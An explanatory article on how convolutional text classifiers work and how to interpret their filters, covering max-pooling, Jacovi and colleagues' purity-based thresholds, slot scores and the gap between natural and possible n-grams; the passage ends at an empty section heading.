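# What Convolutional Filters Learn in Text Classifiers, and How to Read Them

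## How a convolutional text classifier works

Text classification assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a product review, or sport or business for a news story. A convolutional neural network (CNN) does this with filters, small sets of learned weights that slide along the text and give every short run of words a score. The network keeps each filter's highest score and computes the class from those scores alone.

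The design comes from computer vision, where it detects an object anywhere in an image. Ronan Collobert, Jason Weston and colleagues brought it to language processing in 2011. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, introduced the version now called TextCNN, which applies a single convolutional layer to pretrained word vectors. With little tuning, the network beat the best published results on four of seven benchmark tasks, all four about sentiment or opinion. Because there is only one layer of filters between the words and the final calculation, every number in the network can be traced to particular words. This makes it convenient for studying what a trained classifier has learned from its data.

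### From words to class probabilities

Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, write the whole network in four lines. The first line turns text into numbers:

$$\mathbf{u}_i = [\mathbf{w}_i; \ldots; \mathbf{w}_{i+\ell-1}]$$

The network represents each word by a word embedding $\mathbf{w}$, a vector of $d$ numbers. An n-gram is a run of $\ell$ consecutive words. Joining its embeddings end to end gives a single vector $\mathbf{u}_i$, where $i$ is the n-gram's starting position. A text of $n$ words contains $n-\ell+1$ such n-grams.

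In the second line a filter $\mathbf{f}_j$ scores the n-gram:

$$F_{ij} = \langle \mathbf{u}_i, \mathbf{f}_j \rangle$$

The filter has one weight for each entry of $\mathbf{u}_i$, and the score is their inner product, which is the sum of each entry multiplied by its weight. The weights fall into $\ell$ slots, one for each word position, so a three-word filter over embeddings of 300 numbers has three slots of 300 weights each.

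The third line is global max-pooling:

$$p_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(\max_i F_{ij})$$

The classifier keeps only the highest score that filter $j$ gave in this text and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, to get the pooled value $p_j$. This discards all other information about the text, including where the highest-scoring n-gram was and how many others scored almost as high.

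The last line computes the answer:

$$\mathbf{o} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{p})$$

The matrix $\mathbf{W}$ holds one weight for every pair of class and filter, so the score $z_k$ for class $k$ is a weighted sum of the pooled values. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, $o_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_{k'} e^{z_{k'}}$.

Kim's original model differs slightly in that it adds a constant, the bias, to each filter's scores and applies the nonlinear function before pooling. This hardly matters for reading a filter, because the bias shifts all of the filter's scores by the same amount and ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. The same n-gram therefore scores highest unless every score is negative, in which case the pooled value is zero either way.

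Real networks use filters of several lengths in parallel. Kim used 100 filters of each length: three, four and five words. Jacovi and colleagues kept their networks small enough to inspect by eye, with 10 or 50 filters, lengths of two to four words and embeddings of 50 numbers. They trained the networks to separate positive from negative reviews in three collections: MR (about 10,000 short film reviews), Elec (200,000 training reviews of electronic products) and Yelp (560,000 training reviews of businesses).

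Training determines what each filter detects by adjusting the filters, the final layer and usually the embeddings to reduce classification errors. In the vectors that Kim started from, the nearest neighbour of *bad* is *good*, presumably because the two words fill the same grammatical role. After training on the sentiment of film reviews, the nearest neighbours of *bad* were *terrible*, *horrible* and *lousy*. On the film-review benchmark MR, replacing random starting vectors with ready-made ones raised accuracy from 76.1% to 81.0%. Adjusting the ready-made vectors during training added only another half point, so filters can apparently compensate for much of the similarity between the vectors of opposites.

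### "Not very good", by hand

Take embeddings of two numbers each: *not* = (-1, 0), *very* = (0, 1) and *good* = (2, 0). Take one two-word filter whose slots are (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 0). The text "not very good" contains two n-grams of that length, and their scores are

$$\text{not very: } (-1)(0.5) + (0)(1) + (0)(1.5) + (1)(0) = -0.5$$

$$\text{very good: } (0)(0.5) + (1)(1) + (2)(1.5) + (0)(0) = 4$$

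Max-pooling keeps the 4. The text "very good" would also give 4, so the negation has no effect on this filter's pooled value. Suppose the final layer gives the pooled value a weight of 0.5 for the positive class and -0.5 for the negative class. The class scores are then 2 and -2, and softmax gives "not very good" a 98% probability of being positive.

A second filter, with slots (-2, 0) and (0, 1), can correct this. It gives "not very" a score of 3 and "very good" a score of 0. If its weights in the final layer are -1 for positive and 1 for negative, the class scores for "not very good" become -1 and 1, and the probability of positive falls to 12%. But a text such as "very good, not very expensive" also contains both n-grams. As long as no other pair of words in it scores higher, it produces the same two pooled values and is also classified as negative.

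A longer filter is the better remedy because the whole phrase then fits in one window. In Jacovi and colleagues' Elec network, one three-word filter gave "am very satisfied" a score of 9.26 and "not very satisfied" only 4.66. The failure in the hand-worked example therefore comes from the window's length, and training can overcome it when the negation is close enough. If a few more words separate *not* from *good*, no three-word filter can contain both.

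### Present use

Most of the field now uses transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia, 2024) places large language models at the forefront and lists CNNs among the earlier foundational deep models. Even when cost is the deciding factor, the usual recommendation is a smaller transformer. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared BERT-family transformers, trained further on labelled examples, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two large language models that were given only instructions. On four standard benchmarks, the smaller models were at least as accurate, and they were much cheaper and faster.

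There is still a case for using smaller models. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025), energy use for the same task varied by more than six orders of magnitude, and the traditional models always used less than any large language model. A linear model over word counts was also more accurate than several of the large language models, although it had been trained on the task and they had not. These results support small classifiers in general but give no particular reason to prefer a CNN.

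When CNNs appear in recent work, they are often baselines. *Seq103* (2026), a project that searches automatically for compact network designs, uses Kim's TextCNN as one of its five baselines for text. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) instead had Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model, write the weights of a text CNN directly, without training. Given only the names of four news categories and a list of 2,000 frequent words, it produced a network that classified 83.9% of test articles correctly. Ordinary training needed roughly 9,200 labelled articles to match that. However, a network that was also written directly but ignores word order reached 84.5%, so the experiment provides a lot of evidence about single words but very little about n-grams.

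The most substantial current example is a working component in *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026), which trains large language models to analyse reports of cyber attacks. When a model fails on a question, the training procedure shows it the correct answer, asks for reasoning that leads to it, and uses the better responses as training material. A standard TextCNN helps decide which responses are good enough. It has 384 filters for each of the lengths three, four and five, and accepts a text if it gives "good" a probability of at least 0.5.

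On held-out examples, this filter agreed 82.6% of the time with labels assigned by a language model acting as judge. It wrongly accepted 1,206 bad texts. In 61% of those, the fault was leakage, meaning that the reasoning revealed that its writer had been shown the answer. The filter was still useful, because removing it lowered the average performance of the trained language models.

### The common account of what filters do

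A practitioner would probably describe those filters in much the same way as the common wisdom that Jacovi and colleagues set out in three steps. First, each filter detects n-grams and specialises in one family of closely related ones. Second, max-pooling extracts the n-grams that are relevant to the decision. Third, the rest of the network classifies the text based on those n-grams.

They trace this account to a tutorial that one of them wrote, *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (Goldberg, 2015). The tutorial starts with a classifier that simply averages the embeddings of a text's words. Such a classifier can't distinguish "not bad, quite good" from "not good, quite bad", because they contain the same words. Giving every word pair its own embedding would restore the order, but the table would be enormous, and what the network learned about "very good" would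 not help it with "quite good". A filter avoids both problems because it computes a pair's score from the embeddings of its words.

Goldberg qualified both claims, writing that "intuitively" the filter learns to identify informative n-grams and that "ideally" each filter specialises. Later summaries tend to drop these qualifiers. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017) states that each filter can extract a particular feature, such as negations, from anywhere in the sentence. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a teaching text, still presents convolutions as a way to reveal "local semantic patterns, such as key phrases".

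Only the third step follows from the arithmetic, since the final layer receives only the pooled values. The other two are claims about what training happens to produce. A score is a sum, so quite different phrases can reach the same score. In the hand-worked example, the nonsense phrase "good good" also scores 4. Pooling returns the highest-scoring n-gram even when nothing in the text is relevant. Jacovi and colleagues tested both steps and revised both, concluding that a pooled value matters little unless it passes some threshold and that one filter often responds to several unrelated families of phrases.

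### Why a filter cannot simply be drawn

First-layer filters are easier to interpret in image networks than in text classifiers. Each is a small grid of numbers with the same shape as the image patch it multiplies, so displaying the numbers as brightness produces a picture, often of something recognisable like an edge. For deeper layers, researchers project a filter's response back into image space and look at the result.

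This works because image space is continuous. Any grid of brightness values is a possible patch, so a filter can always be viewed as an image. A text filter also has the same shape as its input, a row of embeddings, but almost no point in embedding space corresponds to a word. The first slot of the hand-worked filter is (0.5, 1), which doesn't match any of the three words. Taking the nearest word, *very*, doesn't solve the problem, because *good* gets the same score in that slot. The scores can match because an inner product depends on a vector's length as well as its direction.

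In vision, pooling has made networks tolerant of small shifts and distortions. Words are not distorted the way images are, and Jacovi and colleagues think pooling probably plays a different role in text.

One advantage of text is that its units have names. Claude Opus 5.5 could write a respectable news classifier from word meanings alone, but when Ok and Lee asked it to write an image CNN for a ten-class task, its two attempts scored about 25%, where guessing gives 10%. They attribute the difference to the fact that a language model can state what a word means, while a filter value at a pixel position has no such meaning. The practical way to read a text filter is therefore to run it over many words and n-grams and see which score high and which score low.

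### Describing a model and explaining a prediction

Filters can be read for two purposes. Model-level interpretation describes what a trained network has learned in general, while prediction-level interpretation explains how the network produced its output for a particular text.

With only its first filter, the hand-worked network wrongly classifies "not very good" as positive because the filter pools a score of 4 from "very good", which the final layer counts towards positive. This prediction-level explanation is complete and correct, but it doesn't show what else the filter responds to. Finding that out requires scoring many other n-grams. The resulting description of the filter ("good" in second place, preferably after an intensifier) wouldn't show which n-gram decided any particular text.

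The quality filter in *Minerva* raises both questions. Alam and colleagues print one of the texts that it wrongly accepted, with a probability of 0.829. The text contains the words "the provided techniques", which reveal the leak and fit inside a three-word filter. One question is why that text passed. This concerns a single prediction, and the pooled n-grams are the place to start. The other question concerns the model, and it is whether any of the network's 1,152 filters responds to phrases of that kind at all.

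## Deciding which detected phrases matter

The quality filter in *Minerva* pools 1,152 n-grams from every text, one for each of its convolutional filters. Anyone explaining why it accepted a particular text has to start from that list, which is far too long to read. The list also includes irrelevant n-grams, because max-pooling selects one for a convolutional filter that responds to complaints even when a review contains no complaints.

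Jacovi and colleagues give an example from a ten-filter network trained on reviews of electronic products. One favourable review ends with "nice looking and offers good protection". A filter that counts towards the negative class pooled "looking and offers" from it, with a score of 1.22. The phrase isn't a complaint, but the filter scored everything else in the review lower. ReLU removes only scores below zero, so it doesn't discard this one.

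Jacovi and colleagues call an n-gram accidental if it reaches the final layer despite a low score, because no other n-gram in the text scored higher on that filter. A deliberate n-gram reaches the final layer because its filter scored it high, probably because it is informative about the class. The final layer receives only scores, so the network can treat the two kinds differently only if their scores differ. Jacovi and colleagues therefore assume that each filter has a threshold above which pooled values carry information about the class and below which they can be ignored.

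### Setting a threshold

The procedure starts by giving each filter a class identity, which is the class to which the final layer gives the filter's pooled value the largest weight:

$$c_j = \arg\max_k W_{kj}$$

With two classes, only the difference between a filter's two weights affects the decision. *Red Flag/Blue Flag visualization of a common CNN for text classification* uses this fact to replace a TextCNN's two output scores with one, without reducing the model's capacity. A filter with weights of 0.9 for positive and 0.8 for negative has a positive class identity, but it affects the decision only as much as a filter with weights of 0.1 and 0. Class identity can also be misleading when there are more than two classes. A filter with weights of 0.9, 0.8 and -1 has the first class as its identity, although it is mainly evidence against the third.

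Next, one runs the network over a set of texts and records the pooled value $p_j^i$ of every filter $j$ for every text $i$, together with the class $c^i$ that the network predicts. The correct labels play no part. Ideally, a single cut would separate the texts whose predicted class matches the filter's class identity from the texts where it doesn't. In practice the two groups overlap, so Jacovi and colleagues measure the purity of a cut at $t$:

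$$\text{purity}(j,t) = \frac{|\{i : p_j^i \ge t \text{ and } c^i = c_j\}|}{|\{i : p_j^i \ge t\}|}$$

Purity at $t$ is the share of matching texts among those whose pooled value reaches $t$. The filter's threshold is the lowest $t$ at which purity reaches a chosen level, which keeps as many pooled values as possible. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg found by experiment that 0.75 works well. In their published code, the level is a setting, and the program can use a random sample of texts to save time.

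Take a filter with a positive class identity and ten texts, sorted by pooled value:

| Pooled value | Predicted class | Matching texts at or above this value | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | positive | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| 4.4 | positive | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| 3.9 | positive | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| 3.2 | negative | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 2.8 | positive | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| 2.1 | negative | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| 1.7 | positive | 5 of 7 | 0.71 |
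| 1.2 | negative | 5 of 8 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | negative | 5 of 9 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | positive | 6 of 10 | 0.60 |

A required purity of 0.75 gives a threshold of 2.8, which excludes the five values below it. Two of those five come from texts the network classified as positive, where other filters presumably supplied most of the evidence.

Purity doesn't rise steadily with the threshold. Raising the threshold from 2.8 to 3.2 lowers purity from 0.80 to 0.75, because the text that drops out was a match. If the required purity is 0.70, the correct threshold is 1.7, but a program that searches down from the highest threshold and stops at the first failure will return 2.8. The uneven rise also makes the result sensitive to the required purity. Lowering the requirement from 0.75 to 0.70 reduces the share of discarded values from 50% to 30%, and at 0.60 the rule discards nothing.

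That last figure is also the filter's baseline. The lowest possible threshold keeps every text, so purity there equals the share of all texts that the network classifies as positive. A purity figure is therefore hard to interpret without its baseline. If a network put 80% of texts in one of two classes, every filter with that class identity would meet a purity requirement of 0.75 without any threshold, even if its scores were pure noise. Filters for the other class would have a baseline of 0.20. With ten equally common classes, the baseline would be 0.10, and 0.75 would be very demanding. The published code has had little testing on more than two classes, according to its notes.

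### The thresholding experiment

Jacovi and colleagues separately tested the assumption that the network ignores low values, which nothing so far establishes. They used three review collections, MR, Elec and Yelp, each split evenly between positive and negative reviews, so the baseline accuracy is close to 0.5. They tested the small networks, with 10 or 50 filters, which started from pretrained word embeddings and adjusted them during training.

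The test replaces ReLU with a function that has a separate cut-off for each filter. Pooled values that reach the cut-off pass through unchanged, and smaller values become zero. ReLU is the case where every cut-off is zero. If the values below the thresholds contribute nothing useful, raising the cut-offs to those thresholds should not change accuracy. On MR, with a required purity of 0.75, accuracy rose slightly while the thresholds removed about 44% of the pooled values. Jacovi and colleagues saw similar results on Elec and report no results for Yelp. The share of values kept changed roughly linearly with the required purity.

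The filters varied widely. One lost 99.99% of its values, again with no harm to accuracy. Since MR has about 10,000 texts, that leaves roughly one text if the count covers the whole collection. The threshold rule makes such outcomes likely, because purity is either 0 or 1 when only one text is above the cut. A filter whose scores are unrelated to the class has about an even chance of reaching purity 1 at its highest value, and may never reach 0.75 anywhere else. This filter's threshold is therefore probably due to chance, and it makes sense to treat the filter as having no useful threshold. Requiring a minimum number of texts above the cut would catch these cases.

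The experiment gives a practical reason to leave accidental n-grams out when explaining a prediction. It also identifies filters that a network may not need, though people can remove filters for other reasons, such as when a filter's phrases don't make sense for the task.

### How much the unchanged accuracy proves

The discarded 44% of values are each filter's smallest. The model multiplies each pooled value by a fixed weight when it computes a class score, so small values contribute little. In the ten-text example, the five discarded values add up to 5.9 out of a total of 25.3, so the rule removes half of the values but only 23% of what the filter adds to the class scores across those texts. Some of the 44% may already have been zero, since ReLU had replaced any negative maximum with zero, but the paper gives no count of these.

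Other networks, including ones that are not classifiers, also tolerate the loss of small values. In *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) set the smallest values inside several language models to zero, choosing the cut-offs from the size of the values alone. Removing 40% of the values did little harm. In Llama-3-8B, it raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 5.87 to 6.21. Perplexity was 6.67 with 50% removed and 9.06 with 65% removed. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's critical sparsity as the largest share of values it can lose while keeping at least 99% of its performance. This share tends to grow with model size.

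A language model is very different from a ten-filter classifier, so we can't infer from these figures how many pooled values a text CNN should be able to lose. But they suggest another explanation for the result, which is that the values were dispensable because they were small, and their purity mattered little. Liu and colleagues caution that a small value can still have a large effect if the weights that multiply it are large, and this applies to text CNNs too.

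The obvious control is to remove the same share of pooled values at random. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses random removal as a lower bound that any method for deleting weights should beat. Jacovi and colleagues report no such control. The omission matters more than usual for text CNNs because of dropout, which sets a random selection of values to zero at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Common implementations apply dropout directly to the pooled values, as does the network in *IMDB TorchText Interpret*, a tutorial for the interpretation library Captum. A network trained this way has been trained to classify texts with pooled values missing. Jacovi and colleagues don't say whether they trained theirs this way.

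If removing a random 44% of the values greatly reduced accuracy, the result would be much stronger. A second control could then remove the smallest 44% of each filter's values without computing purity, which would show whether considering agreement with the class works better than using size alone. It would also help to classify texts using only the below-threshold values. If these are uninformative, accuracy should fall to about 50%.

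The slight improvement in accuracy matters less than the fact that accuracy didn't fall. Jacovi and colleagues chose 0.75 because it worked well, so the network's good performance at that level isn't surprising. They recommend choosing the level for each model on training or validation data, and the accuracy test should then use other texts.

Overall accuracy can also hide damage. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), removing one unit from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on one class fell sharply. This is less of a risk with two balanced classes, but thresholds could still worsen predictions for some kinds of review, such as those with weak or mixed opinions, while improving others by a similar amount. Comparing individual predictions before and after applying the thresholds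 would show whether this happens.

### Whether low values carry information

Research on image networks gives some reason to doubt that low activations carry no information. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each channel (the output of one filter) of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each image. On average, the half of the images that activated a channel most strongly accounted for 77% of its total effect, and the top tenth for only 31%. In the last group of layers, the top half accounted for 85%.

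So the lower half of a channel's range carried between a sixth and a quarter of its effect, which is not negligible. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) likewise found signs that image networks use several ranges of activation, and argues that a high threshold gives only a partial view of a unit. Both findings count against any hard cut-off. They fit better with what Jacovi and colleagues eventually conclude, that the threshold is "presumably soft" and a value's influence fades as it gets smaller instead of stopping abruptly at 2.8.

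Madasu and Rao (2019) present a more direct challenge using text. In *Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification*, they changed the pooling step so that each filter passed on its second-highest score, or its third-highest, and so on. Accuracy went up and down with no clear pattern, and they concluded that a value's size has no apparent relation to its importance for the task.

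That conclusion seems too strong. If each network was trained with its own pooling rule, as is usual, the filters could adapt to that rule, for instance by scoring several overlapping n-grams highly around the same informative word. The experiment would then show that training can work about as well with the third-highest score as with the highest, but not that scores of 1.22 and 6 from the same filter in a finished network are equally informative. The threshold depends on how informative those scores are relative to each other.

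### Agreement and influence

Purity measures how often a filter's class identity agrees with the network's output, not whether the filter contributed to that output. Suppose two filters respond to the same words, *terrible* and *awful*, with identical scores, but the final layer gives one a large weight for the negative class and the other a weight barely above zero. Both have the same purity at every threshold, but removing the second could leave every prediction unchanged. Conversely, a filter that detects rare words of praise might strongly raise the positive score in mostly critical reviews, yet have low purity because the other filters nearly always outweigh it.

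Jacovi and colleagues say they use correlation because they can't directly measure which pooled values influence the decision. With a linear final layer, though, one can measure this directly. Setting a pooled value to zero changes the difference between two class scores by exactly that value times the gap between its weights for the two classes. In the hand-worked network for "not very good", the second filter has a value of 3 and a weight gap of 2, so it adds 6 points to the negative side, while the first filter adds 4 to the positive side. Setting the second filter's value to zero turns the prediction positive. Repeating this for every filter and text takes very little computation, and the results could appear beside the purity figures.

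Researchers on image networks have debated a similar gap between agreement and influence. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) uses an index of class selectivity, which is 0 if a unit's average activity is the same for every class and 1 if the unit is active for only one class. According to *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, selectivity poorly predicted a unit's importance for overall accuracy in experiments that removed units. The paper argues that selective units still matter a great deal for particular classes. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) attributes the conflicting results partly to redundancy. When several units do the same job, removing one has little effect because the others make up for it.

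Redundancy probably doesn't explain why one text filter lost 99.99% of its values, since a duplicate of a useful filter would have had the same high purity and kept many more of them. Redundancy may well help explain the 44%, however. Removing one filter's low values could discard real information without hurting classification, because another filter has a high value for the same review.

Measures like purity also have the drawback that they use only texts where the unit is active. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a unit that responds to pets. Describing it as a unit that responds to animals would get a perfect score, because every input that activates it fits the description, even though the description is too broad. They call this measure recall because they treat the description as a prediction of when the unit will be active. Jacovi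 and colleagues call the same fraction a form of precision because they treat the filter as a prediction of the class.

Oikarinen and colleagues prefer measures that also count the cases a unit misses. One is intersection over union, which is the number of texts that both activate the unit and belong to the class, divided by the number that do either. In the ten-text example, a threshold of 3.9 has perfect purity but captures only three of the six positive texts, so it scores 0.50. The best score, 0.63, comes at a threshold of 1.7. But this would be a poor way to set thresholds for text filters, because a filter for "works great" should not activate on most positive reviews, and intersection over union would penalise it for that. A simpler remedy is to report the share of texts that pass the threshold alongside purity, as Jacovi and colleagues propose.

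### Text length, number of filters and later layers

Longer texts tend to have higher pooled values because they offer more n-grams to choose from. Boureau, Ponce and LeCun (2010), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Feature Pooling in Visual Recognition*, worked out the effect for image features and note that the analysis also applies to text. If a feature has probability $\alpha$ of appearing at any one position, and the positions are independent, the probability that max-pooling finds it somewhere among $P$ positions is

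$$1-(1-\alpha)^P$$

Suppose 1% of three-word n-grams pass a filter's threshold by chance. A 20-word text contains 18 such n-grams, and the probability that at least one passes is 17%. For a 200-word review, it is 86%. With graded scores, the maximum also tends to rise with text length. If the scores follow an exponential distribution, which has many small values and a few large ones, the average maximum is 3.5 times the mean score in the short text and 5.9 times in the long one. Neighbouring n-grams share words, so they aren't independent, and the true effect will be weaker but in the same direction.

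A fixed threshold therefore lets more accidental n-grams through in long texts, which can raise or lower purity. If unhappy customers write longer reviews, for example, negative filters will have higher pooled values in negative reviews simply because those reviews contain more n-grams. MR, the collection for which Jacovi and colleagues give their full results, contains only short texts, so length should matter least there. For collections with longer documents, it would be worth computing purity separately for short and long texts. Padding texts to the same length doesn't remove the problem. *Predicting near-term glaucoma progression* describes a text CNN for clinical notes that pads or cuts every note to 770 tokens (words or similar units). All n-grams of pure padding get the same score, so a short note still has fewer different n-grams than a long one.

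Purity also depends on how many filters the network has. Jacovi and colleagues observe that with more filters, each one agrees less with the final decision, so a fixed purity threshold discards more values. In a toy model, each filter pushes equally hard towards one of two classes, chosen by coin toss, and the majority decides. With 11 filters, each one agrees with the outcome 62% of the time, because its own push counts towards the majority. With 51 filters the figure is 56%, and with 1,153, about the size of the *Minerva* classifier, it is 51%. A purity of 0.75 is therefore more impressive in a large network than in a small one, and a threshold that suits a network of ten filters may discard far too many values in a network of a thousand.

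*An explainable CNN approach for medical codes prediction from clinical text* cites a finding by Gong and Ji that more than half of the filters in a text CNN prefer one specific label. A sizeable share may have no such preference, but the rule still assigns those filters a class identity.

The definition does not apply when the network has more non-linear layers after pooling. The glaucoma network passes the output of its 100 filters through two more fully connected layers, so no single weight connects a filter to a class. The same pooled value can raise the predicted risk in one note and lower it in another, depending on what the other filters found. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that attributing filters to classes is much harder in such networks and point to gradient-based methods, which estimate how the output would respond to a small change in each value. Those estimates hold for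 only one text at a time, and a filter that raises the predicted risk in some notes and lowers it in others has no class identity, so its purity cannot be computed.

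## Scoring each word's part in a filter's response

A threshold picks out the pooled n-grams that are worth reading, but it doesn't show which of their words produced the score. With a single layer of filters, this can be worked out exactly. An n-gram's score is an inner product, and the first $d$ terms of that sum involve only the first word and the filter's first slot, the next $d$ terms only the second word and the second slot, and so on. Grouping the terms by word gives

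$$\langle \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{f} \rangle = \sum_{s=1}^{\ell} \langle \mathbf{w}_s, \mathbf{f}^{(s)} \rangle$$

where $\mathbf{w}_s$ is the embedding of the n-gram's word number $s$ and $\mathbf{f}^{(s)}$ holds the weights of slot $s$. Jacovi and colleagues call the list of these $\ell$ slot scores the slot activation vector. In the hand-worked example, the first filter gives "very good" the vector (1, 3).

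One filter in their Elec network gives "still working perfect" the slot scores 1.58, 1.22 and 3.62, for a total response of 6.42. *Perfect* contributes more than half of that, and in third place it adds 3.62 whatever words come before it, because no term in the sum depends on more than one word. In another position, different weights would apply and its score would change.

If the filter has a bias, the pooled value is the sum of the slot scores plus the bias. Jacovi and colleagues suggest treating the bias as an extra "bias word", with an embedding of all ones, at the end of every n-gram. The bias doesn't change how n-grams rank, but it matters when comparing a sum of slot scores with a threshold, because the threshold comes from pooled values that include the bias.

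A slot score also needs a baseline. If nearly every word scored about 1.2 in the second slot, we would learn nothing about *working* from its score of 1.22. Subtracting each slot's average score over a corpus would solve this, and the averages could be added to the bias.

### Natural and possible n-grams

One way to find out what a filter responds to is to score every n-gram in a large corpus and list the highest-scoring ones. Jacovi and colleagues call n-grams that occur in the corpus natural n-grams, and they call all combinations of words from the vocabulary possible n-grams. The slots don't interact, so the highest-scoring possible n-gram consists of the highest-scoring word for each slot. With three slots and a vocabulary of 20,000 words, finding it takes 60,000 slot scores, although there are eight trillion combinations.

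The two methods give very different answers for the filter above. The table lists the filter's seven best natural n-grams, and the last row shows the best possible n-gram.

| N-gram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| still working perfect | 1.58 | 1.22 | 3.62 | 6.42 |
| works - perfect | 1.91 | 0.25 | 3.62 | 5.78 |
| isolation proves invaluable | 0.39 | 1.03 | 4.19 | 5.61 |
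| still near perfect | 1.58 | 0.40 | 3.62 | 5.60 |
| still working great | 1.58 | 1.22 | 2.65 | 5.45 |
| works as good | 1.91 | 1.45 | 2.08 | 5.44 |
| still holding strong | 1.58 | 1.81 | 1.98 | 5.37 |
| *saves delight invaluable* | 2.52 | 2.29 | 4.19 | 9.00 |

The natural n-grams suggest that the filter responds to descriptions of products that work well and keep working. This would be hard to guess from the best words for each slot. In the first slot, *saves* is followed by *crt*, *beginner*, *mics* and *genius*. In the third, *cm* scores 3.61, nearly the same as *perfect*, and *england* scores 3.09. Jacovi and colleagues list the seven best words for each slot, and only four of those 21 words appear in the same position in any of the seven natural n-grams.

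On average across the network's filters, the best natural n-gram scores 2.5 points, or 30%, less than the best possible one. In the nine filters the paper details, the gap ranges from 18% to 40%. The best natural n-grams almost never have a high-scoring word in every slot. Even "a mediocre product", which has the smallest gap of the nine, has the best possible words only in its second and third slots. In the first slot, *a* scores 0.35, while *began* would score 1.86.

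Some gap is unavoidable, because the natural n-grams are a subset of the possible ones. For a rough estimate of how large it could be if filters had no connection with language, suppose that the scores of 20,000 words in each of three slots are independent draws from the same normal distribution, and that a corpus contains between one and ten million different n-grams put together at random. The best of them would score 24% to 30% less than the best possible n-gram. Real slot scores and real text are messier, but a gap of 30% alone is weak evidence about how filters work. Shuffling the words of the reviews and measuring the gap again would give a proper baseline. Jacovi and colleagues propose that slots go unfilled because one filter may detect several kinds of phrase, and because some slots may serve to rule words out. Both explanations need evidence beyond the gap.

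### Why "crt" can score high without meaning anything

A CRT, or cathode-ray tube, is the bulky kind of screen that flat panels replaced. The word *CRT* has a score of 2.1 in the first slot, higher than the scores of *still* and *works*, though there is no obvious reason for it to indicate a satisfied customer.

The likely explanation is how training adjusts a filter. Max-pooling passes on one n-gram per text, so a classification error changes the filter's weights only through that n-gram. If *crt* rarely or never appears before words that score high in the other two slots, some other n-gram in the review will almost always score higher than those that begin with *crt*. The word's score then has no effect on the output, so training doesn't correct it. Jacovi and colleagues call such a score "essentially random".

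Most words are probably in this position. A slot in this network has only 50 weights to score every word in the vocabulary. Training fits those weights to the words that often appear in pooled n-grams, and the other words get whatever score their embeddings happen to produce with them.

If "crt holding cm" appeared in a text, the filter would still score it 7.52, more than any n-gram in the reviews, and the network would use that score. Jacovi and colleagues point out that inserting a few unnatural strings like this could push filters beyond their usual range and cause a misclassification, although they didn't test such an attack.

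The list of natural n-grams is the more reliable guide to what a filter does, provided that the corpus resembles the texts the network will classify. Slot scores are best used to see which words in those n-grams contribute most to the response. A word that appears only in a slot's own list doesn't belong in the description until it appears in a natural n-gram that reaches the threshold. Rules built directly from the slots' highest-scoring words have the same problem, and *Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules* (2019) concludes that neither of its two ways of combining them is entirely correct for filters longer than one word.

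### What a corpus can miss

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) make a reasonable case in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* that searching a corpus can mislead in two ways. A unit may seem sensitive to grammar only because the corpus contains no ungrammatical phrases for comparison. It may also respond to several topics that seldom occur together, in which case the phrase that activates it most will reveal only one of them.

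They studied a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, trained on image captions. Because the words interact in this network, the best word for each slot can't be found separately. They instead used gradient ascent, a step-by-step search for the input that activates a unit most. Searching freely among embeddings worked badly, producing vectors with an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word. A variant that gradually forces the search to settle on actual words did much better and found five-word strings with higher activations than anything in the captions.

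One unit helped to predict the word *race*. The caption phrase that activated it most was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The search found "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" (the spelling comes from the network's dictionary), with an activation of 13.32. This suggests that the unit responds to motorcycle racing as well as horse racing.

Poerner and colleagues assume that a higher activation means a better description. The *crt* example is a good reason to doubt this for CNN filters, since "crt holding cm" scores higher than "still working perfect" but describes the filter much worse. *Motocycles*, however, looks like a real discovery. It is sensible to treat such a word as a hypothesis and look for real phrases that contain it. The comparison uses only the single best phrase from the captions, so a longer list might also have revealed the motorcycles.

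The worry about grammar is easier to address in a CNN, because slot scores measure how much each function word contributes. In "a mediocre product", the article contributes 0.35 of the 6.91 points. The phrase is grammatical, but the filter would respond almost as strongly without the *a*.

The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) acknowledges that a neuron may represent something the corpus doesn't contain, but also that generated inputs are often nonsensical and hard to analyse in isolation. The gap also exists in much larger models. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, found a neuron in the language model Pythia-12B that responds to "i.e." and "for example", but responds even more strongly to the odd string "i.e. for example".

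### A filter as a chain of states

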